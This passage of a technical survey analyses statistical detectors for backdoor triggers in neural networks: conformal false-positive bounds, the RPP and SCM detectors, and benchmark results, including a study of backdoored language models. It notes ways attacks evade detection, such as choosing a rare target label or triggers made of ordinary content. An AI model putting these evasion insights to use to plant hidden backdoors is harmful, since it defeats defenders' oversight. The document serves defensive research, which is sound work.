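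Total-variation distance counts differences anywhere in the distribution, although only the highest scores lead to flags. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) prove a tighter bound for networks that draw a box around each object in an image and name the object. Their bound considers only the most anomalous tenth or so of the calibration scores. It replaces d with the largest amount, at any score in that range, by which the share of clean queries beyond the score exceeds the share of calibration scores beyond it. An operator can estimate this excess from fresh clean images. Lee and colleagues had good reason to check it, because they took their calibration boxes from the network's own training images. With a separate threshold for each group of similar boxes, the excess was at most 5.2 percentage points in any group, so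 a 5% target could mean a false-positive rate of about 10%.

#### Weighting the calibration images

If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, weights can correct for it. Suppose 20% of the calibration images were taken at night, but 40% of current queries are. A threshold that flags 17% of clean night images and 2% of clean day images had a rate of 5% at calibration and has a rate of 8% now. The operator can give each night image a weight of 2 and each day image a weight of 0.75, which are the ratios of their new shares to their old ones. With w for the weight, the p-value becomes:

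p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration images scoring ≥ s(T(x))) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration images)

The proof takes the n + 1 scores without their order and computes the probability that each one belongs to the query. *Kernel-based Optimally Weighted Conformal Time-Series Prediction* (2024) adapts a lemma of this kind from Tibshirani and colleagues. If the data are exchangeable, each score has probability 1/(n + 1) of belonging to the query. If the query comes from a different distribution, the probabilities are proportional to the weights, and the weighted p-value restores the bound.

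This correction works if only the mix of day and night has changed and the operator knows the new shares. A new lens that turns red slightly orange is harder to correct for, because the operator must estimate the weights from images taken through that lens. If those images contain no attacks, they can serve as a new calibration set. If they come from live traffic, some may be attacks, and the operator will then estimate the weights as if those attacks were normal traffic.

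Barber and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, take another approach, which suits gradual drift. The operator fixes the weights in advance, for example giving older images less weight, and doesn't need to know how the distribution has changed. The bound, which *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also sets out, becomes in terms of false positives:

P(a clean query is flagged) ≤ α + Σ w̃ᵢdᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ)

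Here dᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distributions of the full sequence (calibration images and query) before and after image i and the query are swapped. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, so unnecessary weights do not harm the guarantee. If the images are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total-variation distance between the distribution that produced image i and the one that produced the query.

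For example, suppose an operator adds ten clean images a day for 100 days, and the distribution moves by a total-variation distance of at most 0.001 a day. With equal weights, the images are 50 days old on average, and the false-positive rate may exceed the target by up to 10 percentage points. If the weights halve every ten days, the weighted average age is 15 days and the excess is at most 3 points. But this weighting shrinks the effective calibration set. The weights add up to about 139, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.7% instead of 0.1%.

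The formula shows that recent images should get more weight, but an operator cannot use it to promise a particular false-positive rate next month, because nobody knows the dᵢ.

### Premise 3: the score was fixed before calibration

The SCM score, which Xian and colleagues use in their experiments, measures how far a query's features lie from the clean mean, scaled by a stabilised covariance matrix. They compute the mean and covariance from the same 1,000 images whose scores set the threshold. Each calibration image pulls the mean towards itself and widens the covariance in its own direction, so its distance is smaller than it would be for a new image of the same kind. This makes the threshold too low, so the detector flags too many clean queries.

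ResNet18, the network in most of these experiments, produces 512 features per image. With 1,000 calibration images and an ordinary covariance matrix without stabilisation, the calibration scores average 512 regardless of the data. If the features follow a normal distribution, new clean images score about 1,050 on average, and the detector flags practically all of them.

Xian and colleagues stabilise the covariance by shrinkage, which mixes it with a multiple of the identity matrix in proportions 1 − β and β. This limits how much any one image can affect its own score. Ignoring small effects on the mean and on the size of the identity term, an image that would score s as a new query scores roughly s/(1 + (1 − β)s/n) as a calibration image. With β = 0.5 and n = 1,000, a score of 100 falls to 95 and a score of 1,000 falls to 667. The highest scores, which set the threshold, shrink most. The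 effect was modest for Xian and colleagues' networks, as far as their plots of measured rates can show.

They knew about the problem and used a check to choose β. They split the calibration images into a larger and a smaller part and computed the mean and covariance from the larger part only. They then scored both parts and compared the scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They looked for a β at which the difference was not significant at the 5% level, and repeated the procedure ten times. This led them to β = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. They used 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet, a larger collection of small photographs.

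Passing this test doesn't prove that the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the parts have 600 and 400 images, the test finds a difference significant only when the observed gap exceeds 8.8 percentage points. A detector whose false-positive rate is 10% instead of 5% differs by only 5 points at the threshold, so it would often pass. Searching for a β that passes also favours values that pass by chance. The test compares only the distributions, so it cannot show that the scores are independent, which Theorem 1 also requires. Scores within the first part depend on one another through their shared mean and covariance.

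Bates and colleagues fix this by fitting the score on one half of the clean images and calibrating on the other. Once the first half has determined the mean and covariance, the score is a fixed function. The images in the second half and any future clean query are independent draws from the same distribution, so their scores are too. The premise therefore holds by construction and doesn't need to be tested.

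Splitting the images leaves fewer for both calibration and the covariance estimate. With 500 images for calibration, the DKW margin grows to 6.1 percentage points, so Theorem 1 no longer covers a 5% target. The exact binomial rule still works, with an average false-positive rate of 3.4% instead of 3.9%. The covariance estimate also gets worse. With 512 features, an ordinary covariance matrix estimated from 500 images cannot be inverted, so shrinkage becomes essential. The two parts need not be the same size, and an operator might reasonably use 700 images for the score and 300 for the threshold.

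Full conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover, avoids the split. The detector adds the query to the calibration images, computes the mean and covariance from all n + 1 images, and ranks the query's score among their scores. The query influences the mean and covariance exactly as each calibration image does, so a clean query's rank is again uniform. However, this gives only the marginal guarantee, and the detector has to recompute every score for each query.

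### Premise 4: no two scores are equal

Ties matter when a detector's score can take only a few values. Suppose the possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and 10% of clean images score exactly 1. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 1. If the detector flags only scores above the threshold, it never flags anything. If it also flags scores equal to the threshold, its false-positive rate is 10%, twice the target.

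In Xian and colleagues' paper, the general definition of a detector flags a score equal to the threshold, but the algorithm does not. The difference doesn't matter for the continuous scores that Theorem 1 assumes, but anyone implementing the method with a coarser score should follow the algorithm, which, like the conformal p-value, counts ties against flagging.

That rule is safe, but it can waste the entire false-positive allowance, as it does here. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the ties, so the detector flags about half of the clean images that score 1 and the false-positive rate returns to 5%. An attacker can exploit this randomness by submitting the same image repeatedly until it passes. The operator can prevent that by computing the number from the image with a secret key, so the same image always gets the same result.

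### Premise 5: an average is enough

A bound on the average false positive rate allows the detector to flag every image of a rare kind, as with the snowy stop signs. If warning signs make up 1% of clean traffic, the detector can flag all of them and 4% of all other signs and still meet a 5% target.

Real detectors can be nearly this uneven. Lee and colleagues grouped boxes by size and by whether they touched the edge of the image. With a single threshold and a 5% target, the false-positive rate on BDD100K, a set of images from car cameras, ranged across groups from 0% to 36.6%. When they ranked each box only against clean boxes from its own group, the range narrowed to 2.6–5.3%. Grouping by size alone still left one group with a rate of 36.2%.

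The proof for each group is the ranking argument applied to the calibration images in that group. This works only if each query's group is known. Box size is visible, but the true class of a traffic sign is what the classifier is used to predict. One option is to group images by predicted class and compare a query labelled "speed limit" with clean images that got the same label. This controls the false-positive rate among clean queries with each predicted label, but not among actual stop signs, because the classifier mislabels some of them.

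To keep the false positive rate at most α for each true class, the detector can compute a p-value against each class's calibration images and flag the query only if every p-value is at most α. A clean stop sign is then flagged only if its stop-sign p-value is at most α, which happens with probability at most α. This rule lowers the detection rate, since it misses an attack that resembles clean images of any class.

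Both methods need enough calibration images in every class. For the 43 classes of the German traffic sign data set, the minimum numbers are:

| Guarantee for each class | Images per class at α = 5% | Total for 43 classes | Images per class at α = 1% | Total for 43 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 19 | 817 | 99 | 4,257 |
| Exact binomial, δ = 5% for each class | 59 | 2,537 | 299 | 12,857 |

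At δ = 5% for each class, the guarantee may fail for about two of the 43 classes. For all 43 guarantees to hold together with 95% probability, each class needs at least 132 images at a 5% target, or 5,676 in total.

These totals assume that the operator can collect images class by class. Sampling at random from traffic takes many more, because a class with 1% of the traffic supplies only about 59 of every 5,900 images. With the usual 1,000 calibration images, it supplies about ten. The smallest possible p-value for that class is then 1/11, or 9.1%, so at a 5% target the detector can never flag a query with that predicted label. An attacker who knows this will choose that label as the backdoor's target. Merging rare classes into one group avoids this problem, but the guarantee then holds only for the group as a whole.

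### RPP: a bound of 6% and measured rates up to 31%

The detector in *RPP* (Randomized Probability Perturbation; Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how these premises can fail in practice. It screens training images instead of queries. The attacker has added some triggered images with false labels to a data set, but does not control the training. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, so that it learns any backdoor, and then uses it to look for triggered images. A false positive means discarding a good training image.

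The idea behind the score is that triggers are robust. If someone adds random noise to a triggered image, the model usually still predicts the attacker's label with high confidence, while its predictions for a clean image change more. RPP adds noise to each image J times and averages the largest change in any class probability. Low values are suspicious, so with the sign reversed the score is:

s(x) = −(1/J) Σⱼ maxᵧ |pᵧ(x) − pᵧ(x + εⱼ)|

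Here pᵧ(x) is the probability the model assigns to class y, and εⱼ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Lin and colleagues use J = 3.

RPP calibrates with n clean images and sets the threshold at the k-th largest score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded up. It flags any image that scores at or above the threshold. The ordinary conformal rule rounds k down instead. With 100 images and a 5% target, rounding up makes k 6 instead of 5. The average false-positive rate should then be 6/101, or 5.9%, and the paper's stated bound of α + 1/(n + 1) is 6.0%.

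#### The detection certificate

Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate, a condition under which RPP is supposed to be certain to detect a triggered image. Let p be the probability of the attacker's label for that image. Let q be an upper bound on the probability that the model gives this label to the clean version of the image with noise added. Let ζ be an upper bound on the average change in the triggered image's predictions under noise. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, the condition is:

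size of trigger ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

The size of a change to the pixels is its Euclidean length. The certificate assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's label for a triggered image. In tests with four attacks on CIFAR-10, at least 99.6% of triggered images met this assumption.

The proof, however, establishes the converse of the certificate's claim. Noise blurs the difference between a clean image and a triggered one. If the trigger is small compared with σ, the noisy triggered image can't get the attacker's label much more often than the noisy clean image does, so noise must change the prediction a lot. If the change is at most ζ, then, the trigger must be at least the stated size. In practice Lin and colleagues set ζ from the detection threshold, so the proof shows that if RPP detects an image, its trigger is large.

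The reverse is false. Suppose a network gives the attacker's label only when every pixel of the trigger is exactly right, so any noise restores the original prediction. The assumption holds however large the trigger is, but the predictions change almost completely under noise, so RPP lets the image pass. The proof does show that small triggers escape detection. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, q = 0.05 and a threshold that corresponds to an average change of 0.5, any trigger smaller than about 1.6 escapes.

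Computing the certificate also requires knowing the trigger and the attacker's label, which a defender doesn't know. The evidence that RPP catches attacks is therefore experimental. Lin and colleagues report detection rates of 84.5% to 100% on four data sets against the patch attack from *BadNets*. When they shrank the trigger and poisoned 10% of the data to keep the attack effective, the detection rate was 99.7% on balanced data but 46.5% on data where the largest class was 200 times the size of the others.

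#### Why the false-positive rates exceed the bound

In the same experiments on four data sets, with a 5% target and 100 calibration images, the false-positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%. At 31.2%, a defender would discard nearly a third of the good training images.

An unlucky calibration set does not plausibly explain a false positive rate of 31%. With k = 6 and n = 100, the true rate follows a Beta(6, 95) distribution, so it exceeds 12% for about 1.5% of calibration sets and reaches 31% for about one in ten billion. Lin and colleagues also averaged their results over several runs, which makes chance an even less likely explanation.

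The theorem wrongly states the 6% bound for the particular calibration set used. Its proof relies on the ranking argument, which bounds only the average false positive rate over calibration sets. The same appendix derives the Beta distribution, under which the rate exceeds 6% for about 44% of calibration sets. This error could explain a rate of 8% or 10%, but not 31%.

A difference in class mix could do much more damage. Lin and colleagues describe storing a calibration set with equal numbers of images from each class, but most of the data sets they inspect are heavily imbalanced. When one of ten classes is 100 times the size of each of the others, it makes up 92% of the inspected images but 10% of a balanced calibration set. A model trained on such data is biased towards the large class, and its predictions for that class barely change under noise. If the six most stable calibration images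 all belong to the large class, RPP flags about half of the clean images it inspects. Lin and colleagues also mention resampling the calibration set to match the inspected data, but their appendix treats matched calibration as a separate experiment, so the main results probably did not use it.

The last explanation is that the preliminary model was trained on the inspected images but not on the calibration images. Networks tend to be more confident about images they were trained on, so clean inspected images may look more stable than clean calibration images, and RPP treats stability as a sign of a trigger. This violates premise 3 in an unusual way, because the defender builds the score from the inspected images rather than the calibration images, and the two groups are again no longer exchangeable.

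Three sets of experiments help to separate these explanations. All have a 5% target and 100 calibration images.

| Experiment in Lin and colleagues | Same class mix in both sets? | Model trained on the inspected images but not the calibration images? | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* attack, four data sets | probably not | yes | 1.2–31.2% |
| *BadNets* attack, matched calibration, five data sets | yes | yes | 0.5–13.7% |
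| Ten attacks on CIFAR-10, matched calibration | yes | yes | 3.0–23.0% |
| Held-out clean images from CIFAR-10 in both sets | yes | no | 4.0–5.5% |

Matching the class mix lowered the highest rate for the BadNets attack from 31.2% to 13.7%, so the mix probably accounts for much of that attack's excess. Matching had little effect on the other attacks. On perfectly balanced data, where the mix cannot differ much, the rate was still 16.2% for Sleeper Agent and 19.6% for Narcissus.

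When Lin and colleagues used held-out images for both sets, the rates fell to about the target, which fits the idea that training on only one of the two sets causes the remaining excess. They present the new rates, 4.0% to 5.5%, as the 95th percentile over 300 random splits, but with 100 calibration images that percentile should be about 10%. The reported values look more like averages, so the experiment is not good evidence about unlucky calibration sets.

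Results in another appendix are evidence against the training explanation. If familiarity with the inspected images caused the false positives, longer training should raise the false positive rate. On balanced CIFAR-10 with the BadNets attack, the rate instead fell from 9.8% after 20 passes through the data to 6.3% after 50 and 4.5% after 100. On the two most imbalanced versions, it stayed between 13% and 16% throughout. Familiarity also doesn't explain why the rate on balanced data ranges from 3.2% to 19.6% depending on the attack, since the clean images are the same for every attack.

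The class mix is therefore the best-supported explanation for the high rates on imbalanced data, but the high rates for some attacks on balanced data remain unexplained. The training problem is still a gap in the proof, whether or not it caused these rates. A defender can close the gap by splitting the suspect data in half, training a model on one half, and using it to score the other half and the calibration images, none of which it has seen. The defender then swaps the halves and repeats the process. If the calibration images also have the same class mix as the suspect data, the ranking argument applies again.

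## Choosing the score: how many attacks are caught

A detector that flags a random 5% of queries meets a 5% bound on false positives without looking at the image or needing a calibration set. But it also catches only 5% of stop signs with a yellow square and 5% of Swedish information signs. The choice of score determines how many more a detector can catch under the same bound.

### The best test between two known distributions

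Suppose for a moment that the defender knows both distributions. Let p₀(x) be the probability density of clean images and p₁(x) the density of triggered ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best possible detector:

flag x if p₁(x) / p₀(x) > C

The constant C is set so that the false-positive rate is exactly α. No other detector with a false-positive rate of at most α has a higher detection rate.

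To prove this, let g(x) be 1 where this rule flags an image x and 0 where it does not, and define h(x) in the same way for any other detector that respects the limit. The product (g(x) − h(x)) × (p₁(x) − C·p₀(x)) is never negative, because g is 1 wherever the second factor is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Summing over all images shows that g's detection rate exceeds h's by at least C times the difference between g's false-positive rate and h's, which is zero or more.

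To catch the most attacks within the false-positive limit, the defender should first flag the features that are most common on triggered inputs relative to clean ones. If a yellow patch appears on 0.1% of clean signs and 60% of triggered ones, and glare appears on 4% of clean signs and 20% of triggered ones, the ratios are 600 and 5. The defender should flag patches first, and glare only if the limit allows more false positives.

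### A model that gives away its trigger

The defender does not know p₁. Xian and colleagues analyse a simplified attack in which the defender can work it out. They make three assumptions:

- Clean data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ.
- The classifier is linear. It returns label 1 if θᵀx > 0, where θ is a list of weights, and label 0 otherwise.
- The trigger adds the same vector γ to every image, and γ has a fixed length c. A short γ is harder for people to see.

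The attacker wants triggered images to get label 1, and picks the classifier and the trigger together to make this as likely as possible without losing much clean accuracy. The defender knows Σ, c and the classifier, but not the direction of γ. Theorem 2 shows that only one direction is possible:

1. For a triggered image, θᵀ(x + γ) is normally distributed with mean θᵀγ and variance θᵀΣθ.
2. The attack therefore succeeds with probability Φ(θᵀγ / √(θᵀΣθ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.
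3. Only θᵀγ depends on the trigger. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most c‖θ‖, and it reaches that value only if γ points in the same direction as θ.
4. The trigger must therefore be γ* = cθ/‖θ‖.

The defender can read θ off the model, so the defender knows γ* and with it the whole distribution of triggered images. Theorem 3 then applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The optimal score for an image z is:

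s(z) = exp( zᵀΣ⁻¹z − (z − γ*)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − γ*) )

The exact likelihood ratio has a factor of ½ in the exponent, omitted here because it does not change the ranking. The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of z from the clean mean, which scales each direction by how much clean data vary along it. The second term is the same distance from the mean of the triggered images. Expanding the brackets gives an exponent of 2γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹z − γ*ᵀΣ⁻¹γ*. The term zᵀΣ⁻¹z cancels, so the optimal detector's score depends only on how far the image has moved in one particular direction, not on its overall distance from the clean mean.

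The result depends heavily on the attacker choosing the best trigger. An attacker who uses a yellow Post-it note picks it because it is cheap and looks innocent, and it is very unlikely to be the best trigger vector of its length. If the attacker settles for a trigger that works, many triggers fit the same classifier, and the defender cannot tell which one is in use. Real classifiers are also not linear. Xian and colleagues say they use the theorems for insight and that their practical method does not rely on these assumptions.

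### The SCM score

The practical method is the SCM score, short for shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis. For ResNet18, the defender computes it as follows:

1. Run the n calibration images through the suspect model and record the 512 features φ(x) of each.
2. Compute the mean μ of these feature vectors.
3. Compute their covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.
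4. Shrink it: M = (1 − β)S + β(Tr(S)/d)I. Here d is 512, I is the identity matrix, and Tr(S)/d is the average variance of a feature.
5. Score each query z by s(z) = (φ(z) − μ)ᵀM⁻¹(φ(z) − μ).

Step 5 divides by the variance in each direction. With 1,000 images and 512 features, some directions appear by chance to have almost no variance, and without step 4 they would dominate the score. At β = 0.5, the score treats every direction as having at least half the average variance.

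The SCM score contains no γ. It measures distance from the clean mean, which cancelled out of the optimal score, and leaves out direction, the only thing that remained. Xian and colleagues call SCM a proxy for the optimal rule. As evidence, they show that the optimal score, computed with the real trigger, has clearly different averages for clean and triggered images. This is weak support for SCM, because SCM is computed without the trigger.

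A better argument for using distance applies when clean features are normally distributed and the defender doesn't know which direction the trigger shifts them. Suppose the defender rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction, and treats every direction of shift as equally likely. The likelihood ratio, averaged over those directions, then increases with distance from the mean, so the Mahalanobis distance is the best score.

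### What it costs not to know the direction

Suppose a trigger shifts the features by three standard deviations of the clean data. With α = 5%, a test that uses the direction of the shift flags any image more than 1.645 standard deviations along it. This test catches Φ(3 − 1.645), or 91%, of triggered images.

A distance test adds up squared deviations in all 512 directions. For clean images, the total averages 512 with a standard deviation of 32, and 5% of them exceed 566. The trigger raises the average by 3², or 9, which is small compared with the standard deviation. The test therefore catches only 8.7% of triggered images, not much more than the 5% caught by flagging images at random at the same false positive rate.

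The same calculation for other shifts, and for a network with only 32 features, gives these detection rates at α = 5%:

| Shift (clean standard deviations) | Known direction | Distance, 32 features | Distance, 512 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 28% | 9% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 80% | 19% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 99% | 44% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 89% |

To catch 91% of triggered images with 512 features, the distance test needs a shift of about 10.2 standard deviations. This shift can be spread across the features, and if they are uncorrelated, moving each one by 0.45 standard deviations is enough.

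Reducing the number of features can raise the detection rate, but only if the shift lies within the directions that are kept. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which applies conformal p-values to prompts for language models, uses principal component analysis to keep at most 32 directions, those in which the data vary most. It then computes a Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance. This score cannot detect a trigger that moves the features only in the discarded directions.

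### When a distance score works

SCM works only when triggers move the features far relative to the clean variation. Two theoretical results give some reason to expect this of efficient attacks. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) shows that the best trigger of a given length points in the direction where the density of clean data falls fastest. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, for linear models trained with squared loss on a mixture of two normal distributions, the optimal attack direction is the one in which the data vary least. A trigger of length 3 is a shift of 3 standard deviations in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but of 10 where it is 0.3. An attacker who wants a strong effect from a small change therefore has reason to choose changes that a Mahalanobis distance weights heavily.

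Shrinkage reduces this advantage. Suppose 9 of the 512 directions carry 90% of the variance, which could happen in a ten-class network whose classes form tight clusters, since ten cluster centres span nine directions. With β = 0.5 and α = 5%, SCM then catches about 45% of triggered images if the trigger shifts the features by 3 standard deviations along one of those nine directions, compared with 9% for the unshrunk distance. If the shift is 10 standard deviations along one of the other 503 directions, SCM catches about 48%, compared with 89% for the unshrunk distance. Shrinkage thus improves detection of triggers that move the features in directions where clean images already vary a lot, at the expense of triggers that move them in directions where clean images vary little.

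SCM can also miss triggered images because it measures distance from a single mean for all classes. A successful trigger makes the network assign the attacker's label, and if the triggered stop sign's features land in the middle of the cluster for speed-limit signs, the sign gets about the same score as an ordinary speed-limit sign. SCM works when the features of triggered images land somewhere that no clean class occupies. Gu and colleagues found neurons that became active only for the yellow square, which suggests that this happens with simple patches.

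*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measures the separation directly for ten attacks. One of its measures is the silhouette score, which is near 1 if clean and triggered images form two separate clusters and near 0 if the clusters overlap. Another is the discriminant sliced-Wasserstein distance, which measures how much the two groups differ along the directions that best separate them. The table gives the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

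| Attack | Share of training data poisoned | Attack success | Silhouette score | Distance along discriminating directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 5% | 100% | 0.507 | 2.01 |
| Blended (faint overlay) | 5% | 99.8% | 0.473 | 2.05 |
| WaNet (warped image) | 5% | 98.5% | 0.382 | 1.83 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.3% | 92.2% | 0.050 | 1.91 |
| Narcissus (correctly labelled poison) | 0.3% | 98.9% | −0.007 | 1.90 |

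In the last two rows the clusters overlap almost completely, yet the groups differ about as much along the discriminating directions as they do for a crude patch. The theory predicts this pattern for a trigger that a directional test would catch and a distance test might miss. However, the two measures are not fully comparable. The silhouette scores come from poisoned training images projected into a low-dimensional map, while the other measure uses test images, and both attacks use weaker triggers in training than at test time.

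A small distance can also mean that the attack failed. With 5% of the data poisoned, Adaptive Patch had a smaller distance, 0.765, but it succeeded on only 30.1% of images. Tajalli and colleagues warn against calling such an attack stealthy.

A score can also work well when the features are not normally distributed, although the proof that it is optimal relies on normality. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) reports that the normal assumption behind some earlier detectors is untenable for the Dynamic attack, which gives each image its own trigger. SCM still separates that attack's images almost perfectly in the experiments below.

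### The 2023 experiments

Xian and colleagues tested SCM on ten image attacks and two main data sets, CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB). They trained backdoored ResNet18 networks with the default scripts of public toolkits and repeated every experiment ten times. The backdoors worked on more than 98% of triggered images, except for SIG and Adaptive Blend, which worked on about 80%. The table shows the mean AUROC of SCM and of a defence that uses Euclidean distance between features. Standard errors are below 0.01.

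| Attack | Trigger | CIFAR-10, Euclidean | CIFAR-10, SCM | GTSRB, Euclidean | GTSRB, SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blended | faint overlay | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | pattern computed to excite chosen neurons | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| SIG | faint wave pattern, poison correctly labelled | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Dynamic | different for each image | 0.99 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
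| SSBA | invisible, different for each image | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| WaNet | slight warping | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| TaCT | works only on images of chosen classes | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Adaptive Blend | overlay designed to hide in feature space | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | patches designed to hide in feature space | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

The Euclidean column shows how much the covariance contributes. Against SSBA on traffic signs, the Euclidean score has an AUROC of 0.22, much worse than flagging at random, because it usually scores triggered images lower than clean ones. SCM reaches 0.99 on the same attack. The triggered images apparently move in directions where clean features hardly vary, so the movement is small in absolute terms but large relative to the clean spread.

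On CIFAR-10, SCM's AUROC is between 0.92 and 1.0 for every attack. On traffic signs, it drops to 0.76 for SIG and 0.71 for TaCT. If the detector's scores for clean and attack images were normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch about 26% of SIG images and 19% of TaCT images at a 5% false-positive rate. Under the same assumptions, at the DKW threshold's average false-positive rate of 0.8%, it would catch about 8% of SIG images and 5% of TaCT images, even with a valid guarantee on false positives.

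SIG's lower success rate may explain part of its result, since a trigger that fails to set off the backdoor may leave the features looking clean. It cannot explain all of it, because the AUROC would still be 0.90 if a fifth of the triggered images were indistinguishable from clean ones and the detector separated the rest perfectly.

#### Settings that change the result

Xian and colleagues report that the choice of β makes little difference. That is true for most attacks, but not for the hard ones on traffic signs:

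| GTSRB attack | β = 0.3 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| TaCT | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Blended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Less shrinkage gives better detection in every case, which fits the idea that these triggers move the features partly in directions where clean images vary little. A defender can shrink less by computing the covariance and the threshold from separate images, because the false-positive bound then holds for any β fixed in advance.

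SCM also detects some attacks less well when less of the training data is poisoned. On CIFAR-10, when the poisoned share drops from 5% to 0.3%, its AUROC falls from 0.94 to 0.88 against WaNet and from 0.97 to 0.92 against SSBA. Its AUROC against BadNets and Blended does not change.

Some results for the adaptive attacks look unreliable. In the traffic-sign plots for other values of β, Adaptive Patch always scores above 0.99 and Adaptive Blend scores between 0.86 and 0.93. The main table shows the reverse, so the two were probably swapped there. In the CIFAR-10 plots, Blended and Adaptive Blend have the same AUROC to three decimal places at all four values of β. Two different attacks are unlikely to agree that closely, so one set of results may have been plotted twice.

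#### What the false-positive plots test

In Xian and colleagues' plots of false-positive rates, the calibration images and the clean test images come from the same benchmark, so they resemble each other by design. In service, the assumption that future clean queries resemble the calibration images is the one most likely to fail. The plots mainly check the threshold calculation, and do not show what happens after the car maker changes its camera. They also are not evidence that SCM is a good score, since random scores would produce nearly the same plots.

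### Later measurements

Recent papers on image backdoors mostly leave SCM out of their comparisons. *TED++* (2025), for example, tests its detector on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB against four other methods, none of which is SCM. Comparing SCM's old figures with new ones therefore requires the same attack and data set.

For SIG on traffic signs, where SCM had 0.76, *NCCR* (2025) reports 0.999 for its own method and 0.998 for activation clustering, an older method that looks for clusters in the features of training data. Those results are for ResNet-34, a deeper network. The gap of 0.24 suggests that SIG leaves a strong trace in the network and that SCM misses much of it. The gap is not decisive, because STRIP's result alone differs by 0.22 between papers, from 0.41 in Xian and colleagues' measurements to 0.63 in *NCCR*. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences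 and concluded that differences in evaluation methods hinder fair comparison across the field.

Mahalanobis scores have been tested directly on other kinds of model. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) planted backdoors in Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, and scored prompts by Mahalanobis distance with a shrunk covariance over eight layers. When the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt, the AUROC rose from 0.78 to 0.94 as the model trained on more examples and learned the backdoor better. When the trigger was a user biography describing a software engineer, the AUROC was only 0.55, although the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered prompts.

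The second trigger consists of ordinary content, which the model has to represent anyway, so the features stay within their normal range. An image trigger of the same type, such as a particular kind of tree behind the stop sign, could plausibly be just as hard for SCM. Lyons Keenan and colleagues showed that the biography trigger is still detectable, reaching 0.98 with a different score. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and check whether the loss on a query rises and falls with the loss on trusted examples.

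In *IDEA*, the study of screen-operating agents, a calibrated Mahalanobis score used alone had detection rates from 53% to 100%, depending on the trigger type and whether the false-positive target was 1% or 0.5%.

### Recovering the missing direction

Theorem 2 suggests that we could do better by working out the trigger's direction from the model. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) does something similar for real networks. For each class, it computes the smallest change to the features that pushes clean images into that class. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need an unusually small change. In every attack tested, the attacker's class needed the smallest change, generally more than two standard deviations below the average. The computed change also closely resembled the one the real trigger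 causes.

That paper uses the result to repair the model, but a detector could use the same direction as a score. The false-positive bound would still hold, provided the calibration images were not used to estimate the direction.

Even a rough estimate of the direction would catch more triggered images than the distance test. For the earlier shift of three standard deviations, with the features rescaled so that clean images vary equally in every direction, a test whose estimate is off by 60 degrees catches 44% of triggered images, against 9% for the distance test. The advantage disappears only when the error reaches about 84 degrees.

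*SCR* (2026) gets the direction from data instead. It inspects a training set class by class, estimates the shift shared by a group of suspicious images in that class, and scores each image along that shift. Estimating the shift requires many triggered images, but a defender facing the first triggered query has only one.

Unlike distance, a directional score cannot detect a trigger that moves the features at right angles to the estimated direction. It therefore protects a defender only against the backdoor that the estimate happened to capture.

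## Combining evidence from several layers or scores in one test

A score computed from one part of a network can miss an anomaly that shows clearly in another part. Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues (2022), in *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared several scores on a DenseNet, a type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. At a 10% false-positive rate, the energy score, which uses only the network's final outputs, detected 96.9% of the scenes in LSUN but only 42.4% of the house numbers in SVHN. The Gram score, which checks whether correlations between a layer's channels stay within the range seen in training, detected 81.8% of the scenes and 90.0% of the house numbers. The most useful layer also depends on the type of anomaly. In a ResNet34, Mahalanobis scores from the second, third and fifth of the layers they used helped to detect scenes but not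 house numbers, while the score from the fourth was better for house numbers.

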